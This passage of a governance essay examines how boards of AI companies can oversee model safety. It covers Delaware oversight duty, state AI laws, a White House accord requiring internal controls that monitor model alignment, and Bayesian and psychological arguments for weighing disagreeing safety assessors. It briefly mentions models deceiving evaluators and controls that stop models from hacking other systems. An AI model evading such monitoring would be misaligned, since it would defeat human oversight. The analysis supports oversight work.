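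OpenAI's directors would do better than Boeing's on the first part of the test because their Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews evaluation results and has delayed models. A court would probably accept that as a good-faith effort, even though most of the committee's information comes through management, because the test is whether directors tried. Their position is weaker on accidents, because OpenAI has published no rule that executives must report incidents to the SSC. If executives report incidents only when they see fit, those reports would resemble Muilenburg's reports to Boeing's board.

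On the second part, the attack on Hugging Face is comparable to the first 737 MAX crash, and the directors have had a red flag since at least July 2026. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing the investigation, which is the kind of response a court would look for. But the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders, so enforcing its directors' duties falls largely to the attorneys general who negotiated the 2025 agreements. Stockholders could sue only over the conduct of the commercial company's board.

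The reasoning is also weaker for AI because Delaware's courts have mostly applied the oversight duty where a company broke the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to see the dangers of subprime mortgages, because taking business risks is what companies do. Regulators had detailed safety rules for ice cream and airplanes, but releasing a model with mediocre safeguards may break no law, and a judge could treat it as a business risk that went badly.

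SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaching a framework now violates California law. A Delaware board that makes no effort to find out whether staff follow the framework is therefore closer to Blue Bell's position than it was before 2026. But a vague framework is harder to breach, so it gives directors less to monitor.

The *Caremark* duty mainly protects the company and its stockholders. If an AI model helped somebody cause a disaster, the victims could not use *Caremark* to sue the directors, and the stockholders would have to show that the company itself had been harmed. Many stockholders of a private AI company are employees and investors who want it to grow quickly, so they may not want to sue the board for launching a model too soon. These suits also come after the harm, too late to stop the kind of accident that safety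 frameworks are supposed to prevent. The Boeing ruling came almost three years after the first crash.

### What the AI rules add

The most detailed rules for directors of AI companies are voluntary. The clearest are in the European Union's Code of Practice, which assigns overseeing risk and checking that risk management works to different people. Companies that sign the Code also agree to give these people adequate resources, including access to information. A director could cite this commitment when an executive refuses to provide a document. But the Code lets the company decide which documents go to the board and when, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

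SB 53 is binding, but apart from its rule on anonymous employee reports, it requires developers to inform outsiders rather than directors. Large developers must publish their frameworks, report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send that office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They don't have to send the summary to their own directors, so state officials could in principle read it before the board does. A director can easily fix this by asking to receive a copy of everything the company files with the state on the day it files.

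SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This helps directors a little, because it gives executives a reason to keep public statements accurate, and a board can compare those statements with what it was told in private.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to tell the state about a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The Act does not require them to report incidents to the board. But to meet the deadline, a company needs a way to pass news of incidents up quickly, and directors could ask to be included.

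Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit could give directors an independent account of a company's controls, which they now mostly lack, but an audit requirement alone does not ensure that they see the report. If the auditor reports to management, the board gets another summary from management. Directors could avoid this by hiring the auditor themselves, as audit committees do with financial auditors.

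Two California bills from 2025 concern who checks AI systems, but neither covers what a board must be told. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would help developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Rules for auditors would help directors know whom they can reasonably rely on. But under SB 813, a certificate that protects the company in court could become one more official document that directors feel safe not questioning.

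### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main commitments, which the signers call four layers of "controls and audits".

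Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work as intended. Each company will also designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator. The committee will receive reports from all of them and ensure that problems get fixed.

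As written, this last commitment goes further than SB 53 or the EU Code. It gives the committee a task to carry out after reading the reports. The committee is also supposed to hear from the auditors as well as the teams they audit, which would give it the second source that Boeing's directors lacked.

The commitment could still have little effect, because it doesn't specify how often the reports come, whether executives may edit them first, or whether the committee must see them before a release. The companies also did not agree on what makes a committee independent. OpenAI might point to the SSC, though that is a committee of the nonprofit's board. The internal team both checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed, so it has an incentive to report that its own fixes are complete.

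No one outside the companies chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies said they would meet regularly to agree on standards, and that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Until then, a company that quietly drops its commitment may not be breaking any law.

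The promise could still matter in a Delaware court. Boeing's stockholders had to show that the directors knew what a proper system looked like, and they relied partly on one director's memory of another company's meetings. Stockholders of an AI company could point to a document that its own chief executive signed. In November the accounting firm EY also published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which explains how directors can oversee AI more actively. EY sells this kind of advice, so it stands to gain when directors are worried. But a director who has read the accord, and whose committee still hears only from management a year later, would find it hard to argue that no better system had been proposed.

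## How should a board weigh sources that disagree?

If a committee of directors hears from several sources, as intended under the White House accord, two of those sources will eventually disagree about whether a model is safe to release. Counting the reports on each side is a poor way to decide, because several reports based on the same evidence can be worth no more than one. The directors need to find out how each source reached its conclusion, and to agree in advance on what to do if the sources still disagree.

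### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose that 30% of new models are unsafe. The company's evaluators flag 80% of the unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. They clear the rest. Out of 1,000 models, they clear 60 of the 300 unsafe ones and 630 of the 700 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is unsafe is

60 / (60 + 630) ≈ 9%.

Now an outside laboratory with the same error rates tests every model from scratch. If its mistakes are unrelated to the company's, it also clears 12 of those 60 unsafe models and 567 of the 630 safe ones. After two clearances, the chance is

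12 / (12 + 567) ≈ 2%.

If the laboratory only reanalyzes the company's data, it will always reach the company's conclusion. The directors then have two clearances, but the chance that the model is unsafe is still 9%, and it would not change if eight more laboratories reanalyzed the same data.

Suppose instead that the laboratory does its own tests and flags a model that the company cleared. It does this for 48 of the 60 unsafe models and 63 of the 630 safe ones, so the chance is

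48 / (48 + 63) ≈ 43%.

With these error rates, a flag is stronger evidence than a clearance. An unsafe model is eight times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, but a safe model is only 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to be cleared. Together, the two verdicts therefore raise the chance that the model is unsafe above the 30% estimated before testing.

| What the directors have heard | Unsafe models per 1,000 | Safe models per 1,000 | Chance that the model is unsafe |
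|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company clears it | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Both clear it, but the laboratory reworks the company's data | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Both clear it, and the laboratory copies the company half the time | 36 | 599 | 6% |
| Both clear it independently | 12 | 567 | 2% |
| The company clears it and the laboratory flags it | 48 | 63 | 43% |
| The company and the laboratory clear it, and a third assessor flags it | 10 | 57 | 14% |

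If a laboratory copies the company half the time, its agreement adds some information, but less than an independent laboratory's would. When it disagrees, the chance is still 43%, because a laboratory that disagrees can't have been copying. So directors should give less weight to agreement between closely connected sources, but take disagreement between them seriously.

The last row shows why a majority of assessors shouldn't decide. A board that wanted to be 90% sure a model was safe would approve it after one clearance (91%) but should refuse it after two clearances and one flag (86%).

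Which source flags a model also matters. Suppose the company's evaluators catch only 40% of unsafe models and everything else stays the same. A model is then about 70% likely to be unsafe if the laboratory flags it and the evaluators clear it, and about 28% likely if the evaluators flag it and the laboratory clears it.

### How sources become dependent

Dependence between sources is easiest to notice when they share data, as when a reviewer works only from transcripts the company supplies. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in 2023, when much of what Sutskever told them came from Murati.

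Two laboratories can collect their own data and still miss the same problems because they use the same tests. If both test only in English, both will clear a model whose safeguards fail in one uncommon language. They may also use the same AI model to read their transcripts, and it could fail to detect the same kind of deception in both sets.

Assessors who never communicate can still share a bias if the same company pays them. Two laboratories that hope for another contract from the company each have a reason to describe a borderline result as a pass. Two internal teams that report to the same executive have a similar incentive.

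A board could measure how often two assessors miss the same weaknesses by having someone plant 50 in a test version of a model. If each assessor misses ten and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they have eight in common, they are close to being one source. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the exercise is better for comparing assessors than for measuring how good they are.

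### Does organised disagreement work?

Some of the most relevant thinking about this comes from the study of American foreign policy. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) argues that a president should organise disagreements among advisers into a balanced debate instead of suppressing them. This requires the president to ensure that someone argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

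George's conditions are demanding. The advisers must sincerely hold different views, and none can have far more power, information, analytical help or persuasive skill than the others. The president must take part, and there must be enough time to argue. An AI company's release meeting would usually fail the condition about resources, because the executives have hundreds of staff and a dissenting evaluator may have none.

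George wanted the president's national security assistant to manage the debate as a "custodian". The custodian should not also advise on policy, defend existing policy in public, look after the president's political power or carry out decisions. For an AI company, this suggests that whoever runs the release meeting should not be an executive who recommends the launch or will have to announce it.

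Moens tested these ideas in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, using four foreign policy issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, including arms control and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the basic principles sound, but the system did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. He thought the custodian could help in such cases by joining the debate, and that presidents should choose advisers with a reasonable range of opinions. A board likewise can't expect a good meeting procedure to make up for hiring three evaluators with the same outlook.

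*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors. It also acknowledged that governments had applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. George co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent check on his idea.

A simpler method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whether or not they believe the arguments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

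Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which four people sat behind partitions and seemed to discuss by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low amount, and the experimenters wrote all the messages that appeared to come from the other members. In some groups, one of these simulated members argued for a high amount, using the same arguments whether presented as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in support of their original position.

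Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed the assigned position, one it knew rejected that position, and one whose beliefs it didn't know. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted objections each time, and participants then proposed solutions. Those who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocates made no significant difference, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the arguments.

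*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports another experiment, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others contained a minority with a different preference, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

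These findings can be reconciled if an assigned critic is often better than none and a sincere critic is better still, although assigned critics did less well than that in Nemeth's second experiment. The experiments also provide little evidence about critics who bring new information, because Nemeth's dissenters could only argue. She counted and rated solutions but didn't test whether anyone reached the right decision. A researcher whom a company assigns to attack its safety case can show the directors a transcript in which the safeguards fail, which should worry them just as much even if the researcher privately favours the launch.

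### How this could work at a release meeting

Suppose the company's evaluators have cleared a model and an outside laboratory has flagged it. A week before the meeting, each group sends the directors a separate written judgment with its estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, its strongest evidence, and what would change its mind. Each director then writes down a first impression before talking to the others.

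Writing judgments down first matters because groups are bad at using what only one member knows. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier research in which groups could identify the best option only by combining what their members knew. The groups neglected facts that some members didn't have, and often chose badly. Written judgments also show a director with doubts that others may share them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a single challenger who is wrong frees other people to disagree.

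Next, someone who works for the directors needs to examine the data behind both conclusions. George's paper gives an example of a debate without enough data. In 1954, President Eisenhower's advisers argued vigorously about whether to intervene in the French war in Vietnam. George thought the debate was unusually effective but none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their arguments.

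The data may show that the assessors don't really disagree. They may have tested different versions of the model, or got the same results and judged them by different standards. Perhaps the company tested the safeguards in 12 languages, while the laboratory tested them in 30 and found that they failed in one. Both reports would then be accurate, and the directors would know that the model has a serious flaw. The 43% figure applies only when directors have two verdicts and no explanation.

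If a disagreement remains, the person who holds the minority view should state it in their own words, near the front of the board papers and at the meeting. An executive's summary of an opponent's argument is likely to be weaker than the original. The board should also meet when that person can attend. President Carter held the final meeting on the disastrous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran just after Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state and the mission's only sceptic, had left town.

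Letting dissenters speak doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George cites an account of how devil's advocates became "domesticated" as the United States decided its Vietnam policy. He also cites a report that Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who opposed bombing North Vietnam in 1965, lost his place in the inner circle for some months. A board could check a year later whether the people who wrote minority views still have their jobs and attend meetings.

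Directors who aren't specialists can help when sources disagree. George notes that experts often have a tacit agreement not to challenge each other's expertise, so someone from another field may ask questions the experts wouldn't. For example, a director with no training in biology can still ask why two biologists used different tests.

Each assessor should also list what they did not test, so that the directors can compare the lists and look for gaps they share. If two assessors clear a model but neither ran it as an agent for more than an hour, their clearances are weak evidence of how it would behave on the second day of a task.

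Finally, the board needs a rule for conflicts that nobody can resolve in time. For example, an unresolved flag on a serious risk could postpone the full release for ten working days, though the company could still offer the model to vetted customers if the flagged problem does not affect them. The directors would then vote. If they approved the release, they would write down why they think the flag is wrong or the risk acceptable, and what would make them withdraw the model. They should adopt this rule before they know which model it will delay.

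Directors can decide by majority vote, even though they shouldn't settle disagreements among their assessors by counting verdicts. *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, a mathematical study of committees whose members have private biases and imperfect information, found that members on balance share more information and make fewer mistakes under majority rule than when they must be unanimous. The model leaves out much about real boards, but its result is a reason not to give every director a veto in the hope of making the board more careful.

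### What disagreement costs

More assessors mean more false alarms. If any flag can hold up a release, two independent assessors with the error rates above will delay 19% of safe models, and five will delay 41%. But the share of unsafe models that every assessor misses falls from 4% to about 0.03%. The extra delays could be justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they wouldn't be for a minor update.

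The debate also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counterplan, but took longer to finish. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), a study of middle managers, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner found that practice reduced the time such methods needed. They also found that structured conflict led to better decisions than seeking consensus, but that people accepted those decisions less readily.

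A ten-day procedure is too slow for an emergency like the July 2026 break-in on OpenAI's server. In such a case, a board would do better with a rule like OpenAI's new one, which makes pausing the default response to severe alerts.

Directors can also end up with more reports than they can compare. The number of pairs to check for conflicts rises from one with two sources to ten with five. A board with little time is probably better off with two or three sources that work in different ways than with five similar ones. It would probably also benefit from a short list of the points on which its sources disagree.

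If each person who sees the underlying data has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people and 18% with twenty. This is another reason to let only one expert director, or an investigator who works for the committee, see the dangerous details.

A board that wants to approve a launch may also keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose it consults five independent assessors and relies on any clearance it gets. At least one of them will clear an unsafe model 67% of the time, and a safe model almost always. The chance that a model is unsafe after such a clearance is

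0.3 × 0.67 / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7) ≈ 22%,

compared with 9% if the board had asked only one assessor and accepted the answer. To prevent this, the board can name its assessors before testing begins and put every report they write in the board papers. If the directors want another opinion after a flag, they should explain in writing what the new assessor will test that the others did not, and keep the original flag in front of them when they vote.
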